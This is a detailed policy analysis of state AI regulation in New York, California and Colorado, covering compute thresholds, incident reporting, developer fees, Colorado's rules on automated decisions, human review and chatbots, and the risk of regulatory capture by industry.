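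Colorado's law on automated decisions has no compute threshold to change. The attorney general could not use the law to regulate AI help with pathogens, and a rule exempting every tool trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would exempt most of the software the legislature meant to cover.

The opposite problem, ordinary products crossing the threshold as computing gets cheaper, is easier to tolerate. An attorney general can choose not to sue the developer of a harmless model for failing to file a transparency report. The developer cannot rely on this, though, because a new attorney general might sue.

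### What each arrangement gains and loses

The example overstates the case for rulemaking, because a slow legislative process also protects companies. A developer may plan a training run many months ahead. If an official could change the threshold in six months, a company that expected to stay outside the law might be covered before it finished training. Legislatures seldom change a number in a statute without warning. There is also a democratic case for keeping the threshold in statute, since it determines who has to obey the law and elected legislators should answer for that choice.

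These arguments are weaker where the law's wording is vague. California has no official who can issue general rules on what an adequate safety framework contains, so companies will find out only when a judge decides a case. The first company to be sued will pay the legal costs of getting that ruling and might also pay a penalty. With a rule, every company would know the requirements in advance, and the public could comment before the rule was adopted.

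California has also separated the decision about the threshold from much of the evidence. The California Department of Technology, which studies the definitions, usually does work such as approving and overseeing the state's own computer projects. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited comments for the study through an online form, told people not to include confidential information, and said it would review only comments received before June 1, 2026, seven months before the report's deadline. The confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risks go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass on the incident reports but doesn't have to. In New York, DIGIT receives both kinds of document and also recommends changes to the law, so it should learn more about whether the 10^26 threshold still identifies the dangerous models.

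Colorado's arrangement helps because the people writing the rules know what they will have to prove in court, but it also lets a prosecutor write a rule to suit a case the office already wants to bring. A judge still decides whether the company broke the rule, and Colorado's legislators review new agency rules each year and can let them expire, but neither check makes the prosecutor impartial when writing the rule. New York avoids this problem by having DIGIT write the rules and the attorney general sue over most violations, though the two offices may read the same sentence differently. They also answer to different people, since voters elect the attorney general while DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services, who is part of the governor's administration.

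For the threshold alone, California's July text was probably the best of these designs. It would have let the attorney general change the threshold faster than legislators could pass a new statute, and its limits left little room to favour or punish particular companies. Its main flaw was that the attorney general would have decided both which companies the law covered and which to sue. Legislators could have fixed that by giving the same limited power to the Department of Technology instead.

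### Accepting a federal standard

DIGIT in New York and the Office of Emergency Services in California may each accept a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents, so that a developer does not have to follow two sets of instructions. The office does this by adopting a regulation that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once a developer tells the office that it will follow the federal standard, it complies with the state's duty to report incidents for as long as it follows that standard.

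The two states might not be able to accept the same standard. For example, a future federal rule that allowed seven days to report an incident would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours, so California could accept it but New York probably could not.

Choosing a federal standard also carries some risk for the developer, because breaking it becomes a violation of state law. If the federal deadline were 24 hours, a developer that chose it and reported after 48 hours would be in violation, even though it had met New York's own deadline. Federal guidance, which companies can normally ignore, would also become binding on any developer that opted in. New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal officials, which California's law does not.

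Both offices must withdraw their acceptance if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions, so the state keeps control if a later federal administration weakens the standard. This probably makes the power to accept a federal standard easier to defend in New York, whose highest court, in *Darweger v. Staats* (1935), struck down a law that gave federal industrial codes the force of state law.

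Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) noted in May that no federal standard for reporting these incidents existed, so the power has not yet been usable. It also covers only incident reporting. A developer that followed an accepted federal standard would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports under state law.

### How New York charges developers

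California's law does not charge developers for its administration. In New York, the Department of Financial Services divides the full cost of administering the RAISE Act, including indirect costs, among the large frontier developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed its ownership statement and paid its share.

The act calls for "pro rata shares" but does not specify what the shares should be proportional to. The choice of measure matters a great deal to the smaller companies. The table divides a hypothetical yearly cost of $6 million among four hypothetical developers.

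| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.5 million | $60,000 |
| $9 billion | $1.5 million | $540,000 |
| $40 billion | $1.5 million | $2.4 million |
| $50 billion | $1.5 million | $3 million |

Equal shares would cost the smallest company 0.15 percent of its revenue and the largest 0.003 percent. Shares based on revenue seem fairer, but the department would have to specify whose revenue counts, since a developer may belong to a much larger group. It could also divide the cost according to each developer's number of frontier models or computing power, which would better reflect the work each developer creates for DIGIT. Any of these methods could go into a rule under section 1429.

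The charge makes it easier for DIGIT to hire specialists, because their salaries do not have to come from general taxes. It also gives developers a financial reason to oppose new reporting rules, since they would pay both to write the extra reports and to have DIGIT read them.

### What DIGIT has done so far

DIGIT has been hiring staff and registering developers. On September 21, 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), Department of Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time employees would join DIGIT in the following weeks and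 months. The state's technology and homeland security agencies are also helping.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. DIGIT may be able to draw on outside research. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) describes a new state centre that will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them.

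None of these announcements mentions a proposed regulation under the RAISE Act, and DIGIT appears to have published none by early December. Its parent department asked the public for information on December 3, but *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks, Fintechs And Consumer* (Faridi, 2026) describes that request as being about AI agents that carry out tasks for customers of banks and other financial companies. Davis Polk expects DIGIT's rules to go through notice and comment, for which New York normally allows at least 60 days. Unless DIGIT uses the state's emergency procedure, a rule proposed in December could not take effect before February 2027, so large developers will start the year with only the statute to guide them.

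## Writing the rules: Colorado's attorney general in 2026

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, finished detailed AI rules before New York's DIGIT had proposed any. His office, the Colorado Department of Law, put its first questions to the public in June 2026 and adopted rules on automated decisions and chatbots on November 19, six weeks before businesses had to follow them. The most important dispute was over the phrase "materially influence". Under SB 26-189, a business owes a rejected person no explanation if its software did not materially influence the decision.

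### Why the work began in June

When 2026 began, Colorado already had an AI law, SB 24-205, which the legislature had passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by automated systems. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) gives its effective date as June 30, 2026, but the law never took effect. Its requirements for businesses would have included risk-management programs, impact assessments and a general duty of reasonable care (Davis Polk, 2026).

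In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court over the act, and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint. Enforcement was put on hold on April 27, two months before it could have begun. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Weiser agreed to a stay, while KPA, a workplace compliance firm, describes a temporary restraining order. Both accounts can be right if the judge's order put into effect an agreement between the two sides.

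According to the law firm Proskauer, legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1 and passed it through the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The lawsuit probably hurried them, but the old act was about to take effect anyway, and Tech Jack Solutions mentions corporate lobbying and the governor's working groups.

The new act dropped the 2024 act's risk programs, impact assessments and duty of care, and focused on notifying people about automated decisions. Weiser had about seven and a half months to write the compulsory rules before the January 1, 2027 deadline. He could have started earlier, since the 2024 act also authorised rules, but any rules on impact assessments would have become useless in May.

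### From the first questions to the adopted text

Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act sets the minimum for each stage of a rulemaking. The table compares that minimum with what the department did.

| Date | What the department did | What the procedure act requires |
|---|---|---|
| June to July 13, 2026 | Published questions and took informal comments | Involve a representative group of interested people, before or during the formal stage |
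| August 11 | Filed draft rules, a notice and a statement of its legal authority | Publish the notice at least 20 days before the hearing |
| September 4 | Closed early comments, for use in a revised draft | Nothing |
| October 6 | Published the revised draft | Make the text available at least five days before the hearing |
| October 26 | Held the hearing and closed written comments | Hold a hearing and consider everything submitted |
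| November 19 | Adopted the rules | Adopt or abandon them within 180 days of the last hearing |
| January 1, 2027 | Set this as the date the rules take effect | Wait at least 20 days after publishing the final text |

In June the Colorado Department of Law announced five principles for writing the rules. Two of them, promoting consumers' rights and making compliance simple, conflicted in most of the disputes that followed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a research and campaign group, responded on July 13 with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and they welcomed the department's decision to use its powers.

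The draft of August 11 began the formal rulemaking. An agency has to identify the statutes that authorise its rules, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* cites two provisions of SB 26-189 that require the attorney general to write rules, one on explaining adverse decisions and one on consumers' rights. For the chatbot rules, which it was not required to write, the department relied on its general powers to carry out the state's consumer protection law and the part of that law that covers AI.

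The department itself chose to set the September 4 deadline. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), comments received by then could shape a revised draft, so people at the hearing would be discussing something close to the final text. This was sensible, but it gave anyone who wanted to influence the revision only 24 days to read the August draft and reply. The department had also promised the revision by September 23 but released it 13 days late, which left 20 days to study it before the hearing.

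Colorado also lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed rule, a safeguard that companies often want. Requests are due within five days of the proposal's publication in the Colorado Register, the state's official journal of rules, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. A separate state office handles the requests and decides whether the agency must conduct the analysis. In October the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of what the rules would cost.

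The hearing took place in Denver and by video. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time to comply and pointed out possible conflicts with existing laws. Weiser adopted the rules 24 days later.

The rules have been adopted but are not yet final, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter of December 3. Under Colorado's administrative procedure act, the attorney general must first give an opinion on whether a rule is legal, so Weiser's department reviews its own rules. The final text must then appear in the Colorado Register at least 20 days before it takes effect. To take effect on January 1, it must appear by December 12. The register normally comes out on the 10th and 25th of each month, so the December 10 issue is the last that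 would meet the deadline.

The legislature reviews agency rules every year. Rules adopted between November 2026 and October 2027 expire on May 15, 2028 unless legislators pass a bill to keep them. If Weiser had adopted his rules three weeks earlier, the legislature would have reviewed them in 2027.

### What it means to "materially influence" a decision

The statutory definition of the phrase requires the automated tool's output to be "a non-de minimis factor" in the decision and to affect the outcome.

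"De minimis" is a legal term for something too small to matter, and the act does not specify how small that is. Many people who commented in the summer asked for a rule on this, so in August the department published two possible standards and asked the public which one to adopt.

Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It is not de minimis merely because other factors counted for more. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be the case when other, independent information played "a significantly larger role".

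Suppose an employer gives an interview 85 percent of the weight in a hiring decision and an automated score 15 percent. The score is more than trifling because it can decide a close case, so Standard 1 would cover it. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interview played a significantly larger role, and would probably win.

Standard 1 fits the statute better. The legislature excluded only trivial factors, and in ordinary legal usage a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. The 2024 act also applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, and legislators replaced that wording in May. The case for Standard 2 is practical. Employers and landlords now glance at automated scores all day, and a rule that covers every glance could produce many notices about scores that hardly mattered.

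The department paired each standard with the same presumption. It would presume that a score, rank, recommendation or similar output had materially influenced a decision if three things were true:

- the output was about the person concerned;
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or somebody used it to screen what the decision-maker saw;
- it was consistent with the outcome.

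The business could then rebut the presumption with evidence. Under Standard 1, it could show, for example, that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it could show that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information supporting the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide on that basis.

The October draft adopted Standard 2 and put the presumption in Rule 6.1. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber supported the choice of Standard 2 but objected to the presumption.

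### One rejected applicant

A woman applies for a job as a warehouse supervisor. The employer's software scores her application at 41 out of 100 and recommends rejection, and the recruiter rejects her. If the recruiter looked at the score first, the presumption applies under either standard, because the score was about her and matched the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers in August that the draft went "well beyond the statute", including on recordkeeping.

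Whether the employer can rebut the presumption depends on what the recruiter did. The table assumes that the employer kept evidence of it.

| What the recruiter did | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked only at the score | Covered | Covered |
| Saw the score, then read the application and interviewed her | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Recorded a decision to reject her, then saw the score | Not covered | Not covered, if the recruiter had reviewed substantial other information |
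| Rejected her for lacking a certificate that the employer requires from everyone | Not covered | Unclear in August; not covered under the October draft |

The second row is the most common case and the one where the choice of standard matters. Under Standard 1, the recruiter's interview does not make the score trivial, and it is hard to prove that the recruiter's judgment was independent of a score already seen. Under Standard 2, the interview is the kind of evidence the employer needs. The applicant would then have no right under this act to learn about the score, correct the data behind it or ask another person to review her case.

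The Chamber objects that the presumption confuses agreement with influence. It applies even when a trained recruiter reaches the same conclusion as the software for different reasons, so the Chamber says it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". This is arithmetically correct. If a tool and a group of recruiters working separately would agree about 90 applicants in 100, the presumption applies to 90 decisions even when the scores changed none of them. With a worse tool that agreed with the recruiters about only 60, it would apply to 60.

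A presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence. The employer knows what its recruiter read and for how long, while the applicant and the attorney general have almost no way to find out. If the state had to prove that a score changed somebody's mind, it would lose nearly every case, including those where the recruiter never opened the application. The legislature had also expressly allowed the attorney general to use presumptions to clarify the phrase. Crenshaw wanted to replace the agreement test with factors such as the reviewer's authority and expertise. Those factors are reasonable to consider, but the employer should have to prove them.

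The adopted presumption, now Rule 6.2, seems to be broader than the October one. As Staney quotes it, it applies to an output about a person that was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", and he does not mention agreement with the outcome as a condition. A decision that contradicts the score appears instead as evidence that an employer can offer in rebuttal. If the full text works this way, the department removed the test that the Chamber disliked but put more decisions under the presumption. All 100 decisions in the example would trigger it, regardless of accuracy.

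An example in the adopted rules closely resembles the applicant's case. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

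The adopted list of evidence also includes having had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review, which the August list for Standard 2 did not include. This addition could matter more than the choice of standard. A recruiter who processes 87 applications an hour spends about 41 seconds on each, and an employer would struggle to describe that as a review of substantial information. Staney, who writes for people who run recruiting teams, points out that they have always measured how fast recruiters make decisions but never how they make them.

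### What she would be told

If the act covers the decision, the employer has 30 days to send her an explanation. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, in the draft of August 11, largely settled what a "plain language" description must contain. The letter must give the principal reasons specifically, such as a credit score and length of employment, rather than just cite "internal standards or policies." A letter to an unsuccessful job applicant might add that the automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

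If the reason was a score, the business must disclose the score and the personal data behind it, and if it was an inference, the business must disclose the inference. One example in the draft is an employer that rejects someone because of the socioeconomic status a tool inferred from their work history and location. Some employers may stop using such inferences to avoid disclosing them.

Under the draft, a business also fails to comply if it cannot accurately explain both how and why its software influenced a decision. Strictly applied, this would keep some complex models out of hiring and lending altogether, although the draft contains no such ban. The legislature never explicitly voted for that result, but it did require businesses to describe the tool's role, which they can hardly do without understanding it.

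### What counts as human review

The applicant can also ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. Under the statute, the reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the tool. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence and may not simply default to the software's answer.

The August draft added a condition that the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. It also barred senior managers from influencing the result and automated decision-making technology from assisting the review. The business must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. According to Staney, the adopted rules kept those deadlines and the ban on AI assistance. The act's definition of automated decision-making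 technology excludes tools that only summarise or translate, so under the August wording a reviewer could presumably still use one to translate a document.

Suppose the applicant's score was low because the software treated two years of military service as unemployment. The reviewer must first determine what kind of review could change the outcome. If the software had malfunctioned, the employer could repair it and run the application again. In this case the software lacked a relevant fact, so the reviewer should look at her service record and make a new decision. The department's draft also describes a shop that refuses somebody a store credit card. The reviewer may stop after confirming that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. A human review can therefore be "meaningful" even if nobody considers the customer's circumstances. Such a review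 costs the shop little, but it is probably not what most customers would expect from the phrase.

Whether review is commercially reasonable depends on seven factors, including the harm to the person, the size of the business and the cost of the review. The business has the burden of showing that review is not commercially reasonable. The draft presumes that review is reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies somebody a basic human need, and gives the example of a tenant who loses a home. A lost job offer might or might not qualify. The employer may well have hired someone else by the time a 45-day review ends, so the draft would have the employer suspend the decision "where possible".

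Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override the decision, and that the rule is too prescriptive. That summary omits the statute's requirements about primary evidence and not defaulting to the software. The Chamber has a stronger case on the reviewer's independence, since the statute lets the business designate the reviewer. A business with three employees may have no suitable reviewer, though the words "whenever feasible" probably cover that case.

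### When a customer service chatbot is exempt

HB 26-1263, the chatbot law, exempts some services that deal with a narrow and discrete topic. A parcel company with a delivery-tracking chatbot might qualify. If it doesn't, it must estimate its customers' ages and file a yearly report on suicide and self-harm.

Under the August draft, the department will consider whether a chatbot's output came from completing "a bounded task", such as giving the status of a purchase or scheduling an appointment. A chatbot that works through menus and buttons, such as one that lets a parcel company's customers choose only from a list, qualifies as long as it cannot produce sexually explicit material or hold a conversation about suicide.

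A company's exemption is less certain if its chat window for parcel questions runs on a general-purpose language model. Such a chatbot may answer a thousand questions about parcels and then respond at length to a customer who writes about wanting to die. That last response falls outside the bounded task of answering parcel questions. The draft does not settle whether one such conversation ends the exemption, so a careful company would either block these conversations or prepare a protocol for them. Either would serve the law's purpose reasonably well.

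### Which comments changed the draft

A comparison of the August and October drafts shows where the department moved after the first round of formal comments.

| Subject | August draft | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Materially influence" | Two standards offered | Standard 2, the narrower one |
| Rebutting the presumption under Standard 2 | Independent review of other information | Also consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision |
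| Correcting personal data | No stated exception for scores | No right to correct opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations |
| Data held by other companies | No list required | A list of every company that holds the relevant data, within 15 days |
| Sources of personal data | Identified by name | Still identified by name |
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | The same, with a promise of restraint in enforcement |

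The first three changes favour business. Crenshaw says that the October draft included "a number of constructive revisions" in response to the September comments, which included the Chamber's letter of September 4. Other businesses also commented, so the Chamber did not necessarily cause any particular change. The allowance for cut-offs was already in the department's Standard 1, so part of what businesses gained came from combining the two August options.

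By contrast, the fourth change requires a business that does not hold the data that led to a decision to tell the applicant who does. The Chamber called the 15-day deadline far too short to trace data through several suppliers and asked for 45 days. It also wanted businesses to name only the supplier they had dealt with directly.

The Chamber argued against having to name every source of personal data, because the statute calls for "types, categories, and sources" and the categories would be unnecessary if every source were named. The same phrase supports the department at least as well, since the sources would be unnecessary if categories were enough. The department also has the better practical argument, because an applicant who learns that an error came from "a consumer reporting agency" still does not know which agency to write to. The weak point in the department's position is the October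 draft's presumption that a business knows where its suppliers got their data, which will often be false.

EPIC and its allies submitted comments on the day of the hearing, calling the rules a positive step. But EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft provisions would let businesses "continue to avoid responsibility", as EPIC reported two days later. Standard 2 is an obvious way to do so, because an employer that can show a recruiter interviewed the applicant may owe them nothing, however well the rules on explanations and human review are written. So the choice of standard was probably worth more to businesses than anything else they asked for.

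They did not win everything after October. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted definition of financial services expressly includes both activities. The August definition mentioned neither, although one of its examples was a bank using software to decide which credit card debts to send to collectors. This change and the broader presumption that Staney describes make the adopted rules look somewhat tougher than the October draft. Researchers have studied who usually gains from such changes, but one rulemaking is too little to show a pattern.

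### A promise instead of a delay

Above all, businesses wanted more time. The Chamber asked the department to delay every duty under the rules until twelve months after the final text appeared, or at least to phase the duties in. Weiser's department kept the January 1 start date. It said in the letter accompanying the October draft that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use appropriate discretion while businesses came into compliance.

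This is enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide which violations to pursue, and Weiser used it in place of a delay. He had little choice about the date, because the legislature had fixed when the duties begin and a rule cannot postpone a statute. If he had delayed only the rules, employers would have owed applicants a plain-language explanation from January 1 with no official description of what one looks like. Davis Polk describes the act's start as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, while Greenberg Traurig treats January 1 as both the act's start date and the deadline for the rules. Even if Davis Polk is right, Weiser could have delayed the act that way only by disobeying an order from the legislature.

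The promise matters mainly for violations that are knowing but not egregious, because the 60-day cure period already protects an employer that makes an innocent mistake, unless it does so repeatedly. For example, an employer might send out rejection letters that it knows are incomplete because its software supplier refuses to say where its data came from. That employer could lose its right to a cure, but Weiser's letter suggests that he would not take action against it.

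But Colorado elected a new attorney general in November, and under the state constitution the new term begins on the second Tuesday of January, January 12, 2027. Weiser can therefore keep the promise himself for only the first eleven days that the rules are in force. His successor may adopt the same policy, drop it, or keep it for small businesses only. The promise does not prevent a later lawsuit over violations from January, though a judge might well reduce the penalty for a company that had relied on it.

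Crenshaw made this point before the election and added that the department had neither defined "egregious and intentional" violations nor given examples. As a fallback, the Chamber proposed writing the policy into Rule 1 and defining "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones. The rule would bind the next attorney general until the office amended it, which takes another notice and hearing. But the proposed definition goes too far. An employer that deliberately withholds one explanation has knowingly broken the law, even if it does not do so systematically, and a court could find that the rule contradicted the statute.

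A promise like this also disadvantages the businesses that believe it least. If the chance of punishment for ordinary violations is close to zero, so is the expected penalty. An employer that rewrites its letters in December pays for lawyers and software that a competitor can put off until somebody complains. But some leniency is fair when the final text appears only weeks before the deadline. An end date, such as July 1, and two or three examples would have made the promise more useful to honest businesses and less useful to others. The next attorney general can still publish both without a new rulemaking, as long as they remain a statement of policy.

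Enforcement may not begin for a while. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that xAI's case was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. Staney says the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. KPA, however, argues that replacing the 2024 act removed the lawsuit's immediate practical effect. The order dates from April 27, before legislators introduced SB 26-189, so it would be odd for it to cover a law with different duties. But the new act occupies the same part of Colorado's statutes as the old one, and a cautious attorney general might ask the court before suing anybody.

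Businesses that delay compliance because of the suspension would be taking a risk. The act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027 (Byte Back, 2026). A suspension of enforcement temporarily stops the state from suing but does not normally cancel the duties under the act. Unless the order provides otherwise, an employer that rejects 500 people in January without explanation could still face a case over those rejections once the suspension ends.

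## Keeping industry from controlling the rules

Businesses got the narrower definition they wanted in Colorado's October draft, but that alone does not show that anything improper happened. An office that publishes a draft for comment is supposed to fix the flaws commenters point out, and those commenters are often companies that will have to follow the rule. The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to make regulation serve its own interests over the public's. Outsiders can find it hard to tell capture from a legitimate correction.

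### What counts as capture

In the classic statement of the problem, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the state then runs it "primarily for [the industry's] benefit". An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices or help against substitute products, but above all it wants the state to keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the federal board that regulated airlines had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

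Stigler also looked at state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it is now the standard reference for the idea.

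Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Almost every regulation benefits someone, so this method will nearly always find a group to blame. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of Stigler's article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, through the industry's own deliberate action. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

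- what the public interest is, stated clearly enough that somebody could prove the account wrong;
- a shift in policy away from it and towards the industry;
- action by the industry, meant to produce the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket inferring it from the statutes legislators have passed. In the RAISE Act, the New York legislature said compulsory disclosures were needed to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". A DIGIT rule that let developers describe their cybersecurity in one sentence would move away from that purpose, but it would count as capture only if developers had worked to get it. If DIGIT wrote the same rule because it was short of staff, the rule would be just as weak, but the remedy would be to hire more people.

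Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, which leaves a rule still worth having, from strong capture, which makes the rule worse for the public than no rule. Suppose a rule costs $20 million and brings the public $50 million in benefits. Capture is weak if lobbying removes $10 million of those benefits and strong if it removes $40 million. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, they suspect that strong capture is rare and think that companies now try to weaken regulation more often than they try to use it against competitors.

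### Who talks to the agency before it publishes a draft

People who write technical rules depend on companies for facts. An official at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the agency consults companies early because otherwise it would be writing rules out of textbooks when "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) quotes this remark and measures how one-sided such consultation can be.

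One study examined 90 EPA rules, issued between 1994 and 2009, that limit toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and coke production. The EPA had logged its letters, calls and meetings on each rule, including many from before it published a draft, though the law did not require it to record those early contacts.

| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft, per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
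| Formal comments on the draft, per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

State regulators had about nine contacts per rule before the draft. Companies had 84 informal contacts and exchanged 86 written communications with the EPA over its formal requests for information. One corporate official described spending about nine months turning the company's operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation, which the company delivered before the agency had started work.

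Wagner and colleagues chose the EPA partly because people generally regard it as resistant to gifts, cosy relationships and the prospect of industry jobs. If that reputation is deserved, the imbalance came from the procedure and from who could afford to take part.

DIGIT is now at this early stage with the RAISE Act, so people who talk to its staff this winter may influence the first draft more than anyone who comments on it later. Frontier developers also have more control over the facts than a paint factory does, because an inspector can put a monitor on a factory's chimney, but only the developer can test an unreleased model. The act also requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry consensus best practices", so companies can shape the standard by agreeing on what those practices are.

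An industry can distort a rule without anyone acting in bad faith. In a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials adopt an industry's views and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. An official who spends every working day with AI engineers might come to see a rival laboratory's lead as the main danger and a late safety report as a minor matter. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be capture only if the companies had set out to cause it.

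### Whether comments from business change rules

On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues about each air-pollution rule, and the EPA changed the rule in response to 13 of them. Eighty-three percent of the significant changes weakened the rule. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures are less reliable than the counts of contacts. Law students classified the changes from the EPA's own summaries and often disagreed on some categories. The summaries seldom named the commenter, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry, and they could not separate large changes from small ones. An agency may also find it legally safer to delete a requirement than to add one, because a surprising addition can force it to restart the comment stage. Officials who expect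 pressure may also start with a stricter draft than they want, so that the final rule ends up close to what they intended.

Other studies had similar results. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final text, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. According to Wagner and colleagues, businesses submitted over 57 percent of those comments and public-interest groups 6 percent. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) examined more than 1,500 federal rules under review at the White House. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did.

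None of this shows the changes were wrong. A company that runs a coke oven knows more about coke ovens than an environmental group does, and some of its comments will be correct. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of federal rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They agreed more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and much less often when it asked for a substantive change. A count of successful business comments therefore includes many that did the public no harm.

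Moss and Carpenter also report the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that in a very complex field, even an honest regulator has to rely on the industry and may produce rules that seem to favour it. Those rules can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

DIGIT will probably soon face an industry objection that is true but also very convenient for the developer raising it. Suppose DIGIT proposes that developers publish how they protect their model weights, and a developer replies that the details would help thieves. Officials cannot dismiss this objection, but they also cannot take the developer's word for how much to leave out. They could ask a security expert with no stake in the answer, publish the expert's reasons, and require a fuller version that only the state would see. The main difference between a good concession and one that reflects industry control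 is whether someone outside the industry has been able to check the argument for it.

### Jobs and election money

An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to antagonize one. Carpenter and Moss mention a federal telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and left about a year later for a senior job at a company the commission regulated. They consider capture plausible but unproven in that case, because the commissioner may have believed the decisions were right. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) say that researchers have barely examined how valuable insider expertise is to groups that lobby agencies. The temptation is probably large in AI, because frontier developers can pay several times a state salary. But a state that refused to hire from the industry would exclude most of the people who understand it. DIGIT's first full-time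 employee came from an AI security company, which seems a reasonable compromise.

Attorneys general also have to win elections. In 2014 Eric Lipton of the New York Times published a Pulitzer-winning investigation into how companies lobby them. In one case, Oklahoma's attorney general had sent the EPA a three-page letter complaining that the agency overestimated pollution from gas wells. Lawyers for Devon Energy, a gas producer, had written the letter, and the attorney general's office had changed only a few words before putting it on state stationery. This case is better evidence of influence than a count of comments because it shows what the company wrote and what the office did with it, though it doesn't show that the letter was wrong about the gas wells.

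Companies can also give to the Republican and Democratic associations of attorneys general, which spend money on races across the country. This lets a company help candidates without giving directly to their campaigns.

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections in 2025. That August, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In August and September, Meta set up its own committees for state races. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules.

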